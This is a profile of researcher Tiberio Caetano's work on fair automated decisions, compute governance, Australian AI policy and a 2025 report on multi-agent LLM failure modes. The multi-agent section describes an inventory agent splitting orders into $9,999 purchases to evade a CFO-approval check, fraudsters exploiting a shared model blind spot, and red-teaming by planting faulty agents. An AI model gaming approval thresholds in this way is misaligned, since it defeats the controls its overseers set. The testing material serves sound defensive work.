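# Tiberio Caetano on responsible AI and the risks of interacting AI agents

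## From machine learning research to the ethics of automated decisions, 2019 to 2022

Tiberio Caetano is a machine learning researcher and the chief scientist of Gradient Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Sydney that he co-founded in 2019. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Caetano's early public work was about what happens when companies and governments let such programs decide who gets a loan, an insurance policy or a welfare debt notice. He later advised Australian policymakers on AI and co-wrote two reports, in 2025 and 2026, on what can go wrong when AI agents interact.

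In those reports, a large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to input. An AI agent is software that uses an LLM to plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, observe the result, and repeat until it meets a goal. An agent booking a flight might search for fares, find the cheapest one sold out, and search again with other dates. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions influence one another.

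### From pricing algorithms to a non-profit

Caetano built automated decision systems before he worked on their ethics. He studied physics and electrical engineering, took a doctorate in computer science, and spent ten years at NICTA, an Australian research centre that later became Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO. He then co-founded a company called Ambiata, in 2013 according to his Gradient Institute staff profile, *Tiberio Caetano*, or in 2012 according to a page of the same title by MINT Lab, a research group he works with. Ambiata built algorithms that set prices, scored credit and chose advertisements for individual customers of banks, insurers, telephone companies and retailers. Its methods included randomised trials, in which a company varies an offer at random and compares what customers do. His decision-making algorithms reached millions of people.

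According to Gradient Institute, Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest general insurer, bought Caetano's company Ambiata in 2014. IAG still owned Ambiata outright when CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced the new non-profit. Bill Simpson-Young, who came from Data61, would run the institute, and Caetano would direct its research. IAG was the lead partner and hoped to adopt the institute's tools early.

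Gradient Institute does research, advises governments and large companies, and trains people in the responsible use of AI. It sells no AI products. Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* lists IAG and the University of Sydney as foundation members, and IAG as a source of significant grants since the beginning. The federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) paid for the 2025 agent report. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded training for charities and a public AI literacy programme. Open Philanthropy's *Gradient Institute Australian AI Safety Forum* grant provided a smaller sum, $20,000, for a 2024 forum on AI safety.

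Gradient Institute promises on its website, *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit*, to "answer only to our mission, not to commercial or political interests". Nothing in the public record shows that a funder changed a finding. Still, IAG uses data to price insurance policies, Google develops LLMs, and DISR both commissions the institute's work and receives its policy submissions, so conclusions that suit any of the three deserve closer scrutiny.

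Gradient Institute's list of publications names Caetano as the sole author of only two short pieces from these years. One is a May 2020 article for the blog of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which had appointed him to its Network of Experts on AI. The other, from March 2021, asks whether "next-best-action" systems, which pick the offer or message that a company sends each customer next, could also serve social good. Everything longer has co-authors. He and Simpson-Young signed a 2019 submission to the government on behalf of the institute team, and eight people wrote the institute's white paper of the same year. Caetano put his name to the views in these joint works, but outsiders can't tell which sentences he wrote.

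### Objectives and the people they leave out

The fullest early statement is that submission, an answer to a discussion paper on an ethics framework for AI that Data61 had written for the government. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019), in *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation*, start from how such systems work: they maximise an objective that somebody has specified mathematically. "Be fair" is not such an objective. Their example of one that would do is an instruction to set prices so as to maximise total profit, on condition that the profit margins on men and women differ by no more than 10%. (Even this leaves a question open. Ten percentage points, or a tenth of the margin?)

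An automated system can harm people whose interests its objective omits. Caetano and seven colleagues illustrated this in Gradient Institute's *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019) with the example of a bank that uses records of past customers to build a model predicting the probability that an applicant will repay. A second step uses that probability to approve whichever loans raise long-run profit. If refusing every member of a racial minority raised profit, the system would refuse them all, because nothing in its design represents discrimination as something to avoid.

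An example with invented figures shows how the harm arises. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on one that isn't. If the probability of repayment is p, the expected profit is 1,000p − 9,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Suppose also that one group of applicants has a true repayment probability of 0.92, but the model has little data on people like them and estimates 0.88. The bank turns them away and forgoes an expected profit of $200 on each. Better data would correct the estimate, which would also benefit the bank.

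But if the estimate of 0.88 is correct, the bank still turns the whole group away, although 88 in every 100 of them would have repaid. Better data would not help them, because the system is doing what its objective requires. To lend to them, the bank must add a constraint or a second objective and accept an expected loss of $200 a loan. Much public discussion of "biased algorithms" does not distinguish this case from the one in which the estimate is wrong. The white paper's argument about objectives matters most when the estimate is correct.

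Past discrimination can make a lending model underrate or overrate minority applicants, depending on what the bank recorded. In January 2021, Caetano and Simpson-Young wrote in *5 ways to help prevent AI from deepening social inequality* that if loan managers unfairly refused minority customers in the past, a system trained on those decisions will underrate the group's ability to repay. That follows if the model treats old refusals as a sign of bad risk. But a model that learns only from repayments, like the one in the white paper, could overrate the group. If managers held minority applicants to a higher standard, the few who got loans may have repaid unusually well.

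The Gradient Institute white paper draws on a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected US patients for a special care programme. Its designers wanted to rank patients by health risk and used the expected cost of their future treatment as a stand-in. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected cost, probably because poorer access to care reduced spending on their treatment. The programme therefore passed over black patients more often than white patients who were equally ill. The designers caused this disparity unintentionally, by choosing a measure that tracked health risk less well for one group than for another.

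The 2021 article gives designers five remedies: collect better data, mask attributes such as race or gender, use a more complex model, set a different decision threshold for a disadvantaged group, or change the quantity the model predicts. They come from a simulation that the institute ran with the Australian Human Rights Commission, Data61 and two consumer bodies, in which an imaginary electricity retailer chose terms for fictional customers. The simulation can show how a remedy works, but not how often it works for a real company.

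The second remedy is also hard to reconcile with what Caetano and Simpson-Young told the government in 2019. They called removing protected attributes a flawed strategy that can make discrimination worse, and the white paper explains how. For example, a program that screens job applicants might favour those with more total work experience. Some women have gaps in their careers because they were raising children, while some men have similar gaps because they were unemployed. Without the gender column, the program cannot distinguish between these cases, and the operator cannot check whether women are losing out. The 2021 article presents masking without this warning. The 2019 position is better supported, although Caetano and Simpson-Young acknowledged in their submission that an organisation must hold sensitive data about people to measure fairness between groups.

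Caetano states his own preference most clearly in *Three habits to cultivate when converting ethical AI principles*, which he wrote alone. He had noticed that organisations tended to even out error rates by making the algorithm less accurate for the privileged group. He preferred to make it more accurate for the disadvantaged group, by learning what those people need and gathering better data about them. He also suggested questions for designers, such as what is the worst thing a system could do while still satisfying its goal. For the bank above, the answer is to refuse 88 good customers to avoid 12 bad ones.

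### What cause and effect adds to prediction

Half of the early argument is about getting the objective right. The other half is that a system with a decent objective can still do damage, because its predictions describe the world as it was when people made decisions the old way, and a new system changes how they make them. MINT Lab describes Caetano as believing that the path to a more ethical world lies in understanding how actions cause changes in wellbeing. This focus on cause and effect also reflects his years of running trials at Ambiata.

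The white paper's clearest example is a model that researchers built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could use the score to decide whom to admit. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because they rarely died in the data. This was because doctors knew how dangerous pneumonia is for them and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score in place of the doctors' judgement would have withheld the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

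The hospital's records show how often asthma patients died under the old rules, but predicting how often they would die if the hospital stopped treating them as urgent requires an experiment or knowledge of what produced the recorded death rate. The designers caught the problem only because they could read the model and understood medicine. Gradient Institute concedes that most systems involve thousands of small design choices and that nobody can inspect each of them this way.

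Both 2019 texts add uncertainty as a separate requirement and use "Robodebt", an Australian government scheme that automatically sought to recover welfare overpayments, as a warning. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Where recipients had not supplied fortnightly figures, the system spread their annual earnings evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing, would be treated as earning $1,000 every fortnight. The system would then calculate a debt they did not owe. Caetano and Simpson-Young attribute the failure to officials who did not quantify the error in the averaging. That is correct, but it covers only the statistical problem. The legal article they cite for the episode, by Terry Carney, has the phrase "Debts without Legal Proof" in its title, and quantifying the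 error would not have supplied that proof.

In insurance, causal reasoning matters for fairness as well as effectiveness. Caetano and Simpson-Young suggest in the submission that if the place where someone keeps a car affects the risk of an accident, people may think it permissible to price by location. But race may correlate with location, so a price based on a real cause can still burden one racial group more than others. They call the conflict between direct and indirect discrimination an open problem and say causality seems key to it, but they don't claim that causality resolves it.

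In the 2020 paper behind Gradient Institute's *Ethics of insurance pricing*, Caetano, Chris Dolman, Seth Lazar and Dimitri Semenovich argued that an insurer can have legitimate reasons not to use a factor even when it is lawful and predicts risk. They divided risk into types and proposed criteria for judging which factors may count. In a later grant announcement, Gradient Institute listed Dolman both as its fellow and as IAG's director of data algorithmic ethics. The paper's conclusion does not obviously favour IAG, since it would have insurers give up information they could legally use, though it leaves much of the judgement to them.

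Insurers have reasons to resist the 2020 argument. In *Big Data Artificial Intelligence Dispelling Five Common Myths*, written for a trade body of US insurers, Klarkowski (2025) calls it a myth that fairness means charging everyone the same price. She also calls it a myth that AI in risk rating will increase bias and that regulators should prohibit such outcomes. She speaks for an industry with money at stake, and her subject is American regulation. The 2020 argument does not depend on either claim she rejects, but her complaint reflects a real cost. When an insurer drops a factor that predicts claims, lower-risk customers pay part of the bill for higher-risk ones, and somebody has to justify that transfer to them.

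### Whether fairness can be written down

The main objection to the programme is that its goal is impossible. Fairness has dozens of mathematical definitions, many of them incompatible, and reducing a moral idea to a formula may remove what matters in it.

The incompatibility is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 100 in the first group and 200 in the second would default. In both groups, a model rejects 80% of the people who would default, and exactly half of the people it rejects would have defaulted. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But in the first group it rejects 160 people, including 80 of the 900 who would have repaid, or about 9%. In the second it rejects 320, including 160 of the 800 who would have repaid, or 20%. A reliable applicant from the second group is therefore more than twice as likely to be rejected.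 As long as the default rates differ, the bank can equalise this third measure only by giving up equality on one of the other two.

Caetano and his co-authors cited these results but replied that the conflict existed before computers were involved. Child protection officers, for example, already weigh the harm of removing a child against the danger of leaving the child at home, mostly without saying how much of each they will accept. Writing the trade-off down forces the people in charge to choose openly. According to the Gradient Institute white paper, if nobody can encode a reasonable intent, that is a good sign that AI is the wrong tool for the job.

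This is a convincing answer to the arithmetic, but a weaker one to the worry about what formulas lose. The white paper describes a call centre worker who breaks the rules to give a bereaved pensioner more time to pay a bill. No designer lists every such case in advance. The paper relies on human oversight to catch the rest, but acknowledges that an overseer may lack the knowledge to judge the system's conclusions.

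The 2019 submission sets out a design process in which an organisation measures everything it cares about, estimates how different settings of the system would affect each measure, and shows the results to its senior decision-makers so that they can choose among the settings. In March 2022 Gradient Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body, released similar software, the AI Impact Control Panel, which lets managers balance a system's objectives without being machine learning experts. The loan applicant has no part in these choices. To protect her, Caetano and Simpson-Young asked the government to re-examine whether anti-discrimination statutes still work when a machine makes the decision.

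The 2019 submission states that a computer cannot understand an instruction such as "be fair", and that "AI has no agency of its own". This premise is now dated, because an LLM accepts that instruction in plain English and an AI agent will act on it. Developers still train the model by maximising a mathematical quantity, so the point about what objectives omit applies to them as much as it did to the bank. But the company that deploys the agent now writes a paragraph of instructions instead of a formula, and it has no equation that shows how the agent will weigh one person's interests against another's.

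## Advice to Australian policymakers on compute, guidance and a safety institute, 2023 to 2025

Up to 2022 Caetano wrote mostly about organisations that use automated systems. After ChatGPT made LLMs widely known, he turned to the companies that train the models and to their compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. He spoke about this at ChatLLM23, an AI ethics conference at the University of Sydney, probably on Friday 28 April 2023. The Australian Financial Review, a business newspaper, reported the talk in an article that survives as Gradient Institute's *Watch for ‘bad actors’ in AI power struggle, regulators urged*. The article gives the date of the talk only as "Friday", but Gradient Institute's notice of the article, *Regulators urged to monitor the AI power struggle closely for potential risks* (2023), is dated Monday 1 May 2023.

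### The case for watching compute

Building an LLM requires algorithms, data and compute. Caetano argued that because researchers publish the algorithms and the data is free on the internet, a bad actor with a hundred million dollars could build one without being accountable to anyone. Most proposed regulations nevertheless dealt with algorithms and data. He added that extra compute makes an ordinary program faster but gives an LLM "qualitatively new capabilities". He concluded that "we need to start thinking seriously about compute governance".

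Governments were already moving to regulate compute. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In October 2023 the White House required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). The European Union set a lower threshold of 10^25 in its AI Act.

In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a submission to DISR, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) wrote that capabilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as developers add compute. A model might learn Farsi or modular arithmetic, for example, without anyone having designed it to. That October, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) added in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* that developers can increase capability by spending money on chips, whereas safety requires research that nobody can buy ready-made.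 They expected the gap between capability and safety to grow.

Some of the suddenness may come from how people score the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. A tester who counts only finished tasks sees a sudden jump, although the underlying skill improved gradually. The jump still matters to a regulator, who cares whether the model can finish the task.

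### What sixfold efficiency gains do to a threshold

The 2023 submission went further than the talk. McCalman and colleagues wrote that better performance came much less from innovative research than from scaling up resources, and that buying more chips was enough to keep improving a model. That claim looks weaker now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

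*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast algorithms improve. It placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. It assumed that capability equals k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises per unit increase in ln F, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with a constant training recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

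The estimate is imprecise. It ranges from no gain to a fiftyfold gain across the three families, and a second way of choosing the leading models gives a ninefold gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold gain based on the models that used compute most efficiently between 2023 and 2025. The table applies these rates to a result that first took 10^26 operations.

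| Yearly gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, central) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9× (Ho and colleagues, alternative) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 16× (MIRI, low) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60× (MIRI, high) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

If a regulator sets a compute threshold at 10^26 because a dangerous capability first appeared there, then on the central estimate the threshold will miss a model with the same capability a year later. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 delays this by about 15 months. Each further reduction covers more developers, who have less money to spend on compliance.

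Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models based on their capabilities, with revenue and spending thresholds to catch very large developers.

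The same trend helps the bad actor Caetano worries about. If chip prices stay the same, a sixfold gain each year means that what cost $100 million costs about $17 million a year later and $2.8 million after two years. This makes his worry more pressing and also weakens his remedy, because a regulator will struggle to notice a purchase of that size.

Commentators disagree about how much this hurts compute governance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is one of several proposals for a treaty built around a compute threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such schemes. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

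There are still two reasons to favour monitoring. First, efficiency gains may not reach everyone equally. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, Ho and colleagues overstate how quickly a small group can catch up, because they assume the same rate of efficiency gains at every scale. Second, finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also run on chips. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

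That suggests counting everything a company runs, not only its biggest training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its workloads, and Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute. A regulator would also have to look beyond the best-known labs, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held less than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

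Caetano did not propose a number in the talk, the submission or the October paper, so the problems with the 10^26 threshold do not refute him. His advice to watch who uses very large amounts of compute remains sound for large companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a suitably modest use of the threshold, to trigger notification and closer testing, and advises regulators to keep updating it and combine it with other measures. A compute threshold is much less useful against the rogue builder he warned about.

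### What Gradient Institute asked for

The July 2023 submission is the best record of Caetano's part in the institute's advice, because it lists him and Lachlan McCalman as lead authors. DISR had proposed sorting AI systems into risk tiers and attaching a standard list of controls to each tier. McCalman and colleagues objected that a system can pose several kinds of risk at different levels. It may be likely to discriminate but unlikely to spread misinformation, and a control that works on one problem may do nothing for the other. They argued that tiers would therefore require useless controls for some systems and fail to address risks in others.

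They proposed regulating AI risks according to where they arise. A fraud detector that wrongly blocks a customer's card creates a risk in its application, and existing banking and consumer rules can deal with that after some updating. A frontier model, meaning a highly capable general-purpose model that might endanger public safety, may have a dangerous capability before anyone has chosen a use for it. For these models they wanted new law on development, comparable to the rules for building steam boilers. They also wanted Australia to help write international safety standards, find ways to verify compliance, perhaps sponsor a UN resolution, and enforce matching standards at home. A new expert body would assist regulators, advise the government and possibly enforce the frontier rules.

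The submission's weak point is its proposal that developers must show a frontier model poses no danger to public safety before releasing it. McCalman and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee a model's capabilities or be sure of finding them in time. If that is right, no developer could meet the test, and the rule would amount to the ban they say they don't want. Their comparison with medicines suggests a solution, because drug regulators accept evidence that a risk is limited and don't demand proof that there is none. The submission leaves the acceptable level of risk to future standards.

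Caetano and Simpson-Young expanded on their international proposals in October 2023, before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They wanted an agreement that included both the United States and China, and a lean international body to set minimum standards and certify national regimes. They warned that laboratories that had helped shape the summit might steer it away from discussing their own liability. They suggested that Australia could act as an honest broker because it had little commercial stake in frontier AI.

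The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended in draft that Australia review gaps in existing law and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. In *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), which names no individual authors, Gradient Institute replied that "AI" in these recommendations could be replaced with a new form of transport without changing anything else. It considered this generic approach a mistake for advanced AI, which changes unpredictably, has no fixed use and is not fully understood even by its developers. The institute asked first for a national scientific body to research, monitor and measure AI, and said the remedy was "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today".

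Its impact report records four formal submissions since July 2023, to Treasury, DISR and the Productivity Commission, as well as a paper with the charity Good Ancestors Policy and a joint presentation to DISR. It gives no titles or dates for the Treasury submission or the Good Ancestors Policy paper, and does not mention Caetano having a role in either.

### The guidance and the Safety Institute

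In October 2025 the government published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which is voluntary advice for businesses. It sets out six practices: decide who is accountable, understand the impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep humans in control. Gradient Institute states that it developed the six practices, the introductory document and the templates jointly with the National AI Centre, part of DISR. It based some of the templates on ones it had made for charities with Google.org funding. The centre wrote the longer document on implementation and involved several outside bodies, including Gradient Institute.

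The institute's headline claim, that it "shaped" 80% of DISR's AI guides for industry from 2019 to 2025, is much less specific than that account of who did what. The figure includes every guide "co-written or influenced" by the institute, which decides what qualifies, so a few comments on a draft could count as much as joint authorship.

On 25 November 2025 the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, with $30 million over four years. Gradient Institute describes the new body's scope as closely aligned with what it had proposed. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton tasked the Safety Institute with testing new models, supporting regulators and agencies, and shaping AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. These tasks match the 2025 submission well but the 2023 one less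 well, because they do not include enforcement.

The timing fits Gradient Institute's claim to have helped, but other pressures would also explain the decision. Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, and in April 2025 The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) called it the only signatory that had not met its commitments. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) had made the economic case to Treasury in January, and Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) traces such calls back to 2023. Gradient Institute acknowledges that many organisations contributed. Gradient Institute has also benefited from the decision, since the Safety Institute now works with it on the risks of interacting agents.

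The safety institute's budget comes to $7.5 million a year. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney argued for as much as $100 million.

### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

In September 2024 DISR proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and released a voluntary safety standard at the same time. Gradient Institute had input into the standard (Gradient Institute, 2024). In August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended that the government pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing law.

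Those who want binding rules point first to gaps in the law. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, consider the present framework unfit for purpose, and the Australian Academy of Science, in its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), asks for an AI Act covering the whole economy. Voluntary guidance is also weak because a company can skip the testing, save money and break no rule, so the guidance mostly affects companies already inclined to be careful.

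Opponents worry about cost and about regulating harms that may never occur. Menzies Research Centre's *MRC Submission* (2024) compares the guardrails to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. The industry association AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) is milder, supporting clear, risk-based rules provided they stay flexible. Voluntary guidance is also quicker to write and revise. Gradient Institute and the National AI Centre finished theirs in under six months.

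The speeding analogy works for a bank or an employer that misuses a tool, because a court can identify who was responsible and award the victim compensation, but it works less well for a model that helps someone start a pandemic. McCalman and colleagues had drawn this distinction a year earlier, so they could oppose broad tiers for users of AI and still want enforceable standards for frontier developers.

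The 2025 submission does not repeat the call for enforceable standards. It criticises the Commission for assuming that a pause on the guardrails is safe, but does not ask the government to adopt them. Building scientific capacity before writing rules also carries risk if AI can change as fast as Gradient Institute warns. The institute first asked for an expert body in July 2023, and the government announced one 28 months later.

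## The 2025 report on agents run by one organisation

Four months before the government announced its Safety Institute, Gradient Institute published a study of what can go wrong when a company runs several AI agents together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes six ways such a system can fail and a method of testing for them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the study, quoted a summary by Caetano, the last of its four authors, that "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." Everingham, in *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*, reports that Alistair Reid, Gradient Institute's head of research engineering, led the work.

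Caetano claims only that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system. Suppose a company has one agent that can read personnel records but cannot send email, and another that can email suppliers but cannot open the records. Each is safe alone. Once the first can message the second, the records can leak outside the company, even if both agents follow their instructions. Reid and colleagues describe leaks of this kind between departments. One such case is enough to show that a company cannot establish that a system is safe by checking each agent separately. Showing that teams of agents fail more often than single agents takes measurements, and there were few in mid-2025.

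### What the authors left out

The 2025 report covers systems in which one organisation configures and deploys every agent. It calls this a governed environment, and the 2026 report calls it singular governance. For example, an agent that processes new hires might ask an IT agent to open accounts for them and a finance agent to start paying them.

The international standard ISO 31000 separates risk identification (what could happen), analysis (what one can measure about its likelihood and impact) and evaluation (whether the risk is acceptable). Reid and colleagues cover only the first two, and they say little about impact because a company's losses depend on what it uses the agents for. Their report therefore lists failure modes (distinct ways a system can go wrong) but doesn't rank them by severity. They also largely set aside deception by agents, because they thought most risks to organisations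 at the time came from agents that were not capable enough.

### Errors that travel down a chain

An LLM may analyse a market well and then misread a bar chart, an unevenness that would surprise anyone used to managing people. In a *cascading reliability failure*, one agent makes such an error and the others build on it. In the report's example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer reads "10.5K units" as "105K units". A procurement agent then rushes in materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime and takes workers off other products, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. The company has committed millions by the time a manager notices.

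Reliability can fall quickly when agents work in sequence. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five agents gets its step right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody corrects a mistake. All five succeed 0.95^5 of the time, or about 77%. If a check after each step caught and corrected half the errors, the success rate would be 0.975^5, or about 88%. A manager could work this out from each agent's error rate and a diagram of who passes work to whom. The harm from a failure is harder to predict, because it depends on what each later agent does with the mistake.

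*Communication failures* can occur even when no agent has made a factual mistake. The report describes a hypothetical power cut in which an agent managing the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is out of immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to resume normal use. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

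Reid and colleagues suggest searching the agents' messages for ambiguous terms and ignored requests. A company that does this needs to know how often the same signs appear when nothing goes wrong, or it will get too many false alarms. Later research has not established that rate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures using only conversations that ended in a wrong answer.

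### Agents that are wrong together

Companies often add agents to check one another's work. This precaution fails when the agents share a model, or use models with similar training, and so have the same blind spots. This failure is called *monoculture collapse*. In the report's example, five fraud-detection agents are variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model misclassifies, so all five agents pass the transactions, and their agreement makes the result look reliable.

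Suppose the company has three reviewers that each err 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three err: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so three reviewers are no more accurate than one. In the five-agent chain above, shared errors would instead raise the success rate from 77% to 95% if all five agents failed on the same jobs. If a company can introduce only a little variety among its agents, it should therefore probably do so among the reviewers.

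Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a single agent solved 34.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, while 54.4% were solved by at least one of 30 agents working separately. If every agent had an independent 34.3% chance on every problem, at least one of the 30 would almost always succeed, so all 30 must have failed on some of the same problems. The agents had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which partly accounts for the low scores, but the pattern is what one would expect if they shared weaknesses.

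The team must also recognise which of its answers is good. When the same researchers asked for rough numerical estimates, at least one of 30 agents came within a factor of ten of the truth on 57.3% of questions. The average of the 30 estimates did so on 33.4%, barely better than a single agent's 31.6%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives companies a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence.

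*Conformity bias* also produces false agreement, but it arises because the agents influence one another. In the report's example, a panel of agents at a consulting firm is planning a product launch. One agent pushes for a social media campaign, the others go along with it, and none of them properly considers trade shows or business partnerships, which would have suited the product better. Hiding the agents' answers from one another until all have voted should reduce this problem, but it would not address a monoculture.

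Reid and colleagues rely here, among other studies, on an experiment by Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), described in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. They put 3,299 multiple-choice questions to an LLM, first alone and then after it had seen the answers of six other agents. When all six gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 24.4% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly alone. The figure was 37.9% when the six had been right in earlier rounds. Larger models often made fewer such errors. Without earlier rounds, the rate was 95.3% for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2 tested and 28.9% for the largest.

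Weng and colleagues also had the six agents give wrong answers in earlier rounds and then switch to the right one. Across five leading models, this led the tested agent to abandon an average of 47.2% of its correct answers, compared with 23.5% when the others were simply wrong. The agent apparently rejected correct answers because unreliable agents supported them. Telling agents to distrust each other could therefore do more harm than the conformity it was meant to prevent. These are older models facing a unanimous group of six, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current team with mixed opinions would behave.

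### Agents that work against each other

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and are likely to do. When it is deficient, agents can each act sensibly and still spoil each other's plans. The report describes a retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. The inventory agent orders huge quantities, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent, working from the same forecast, raises prices by 250%, and demand collapses as the stock arrives.

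To test for this, Reid and colleagues suggest asking each agent to predict what the others will do and comparing the predictions with what happens. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises related tests with the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi, in which LLM agents did well when the players clearly had the same information but struggled as they had to reason more about each other. As a simpler remedy, the retailer could require the pricing agent to announce a price change before anyone orders stock, which suggests that this failure mode is not sharply distinct from poor communication.

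In *mixed-motive dynamics*, the agents understand each other well enough, but their goals conflict. In the report's example, one agent must keep products in stock, and another must limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent raises its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent marks everything "critical", so the cash agent demands the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Each agent meets its own target, but the company loses its bulk discounts and suffers both shortages and surpluses.

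This is the problem Caetano and Simpson-Young described in 2019, but it now involves two systems. Neither agent's objective includes the company's profit, so neither protects it. Better models might make the problem worse, because a more capable agent would find the $9,999 loophole sooner.

### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues advise companies to introduce agents in stages, so that the potential for real harm increases gradually. Testing begins with simulations, in which the actual agents operate in an artificial environment. Sandboxed tests follow, with realistic conditions but no connection to live systems. The company then runs a small pilot on real work under close human supervision, before moving to full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the company should find out why before it continues.

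At several points it should also use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. Testers might give agents contradictory goals, withhold information from one of them or plant a faulty agent in the team. For the manufacturer, the authors propose inserting the "105K" error in a sandbox, adding up what the other agents spend as a result, and then timing how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to its source.

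The results depend on the tests' validity, meaning whether each test measures what it claims to measure. Counting messages that express agreement, for instance, would be a poor measure of coordination because agents can agree on a mistake. Similarly, an agent that behaves greedily in a simple game may not do so in a budget negotiation. The government's summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), wrongly states that the six failure modes "result from a lack of validity". The grid agent would have been just as ambiguous without testing, because poor validity is a fault in the tests and does not cause the failures themselves.

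Each stage can miss different problems. Simulations are usually short and give agents fewer tools than they will have in use, so they can miss problems that develop as agents adapt to each other. A detailed sandbox looks realistic but may not match the particular company. In a pilot, the extra supervisors may fix coordination problems without anyone noticing, and those problems will return when the supervisors leave.

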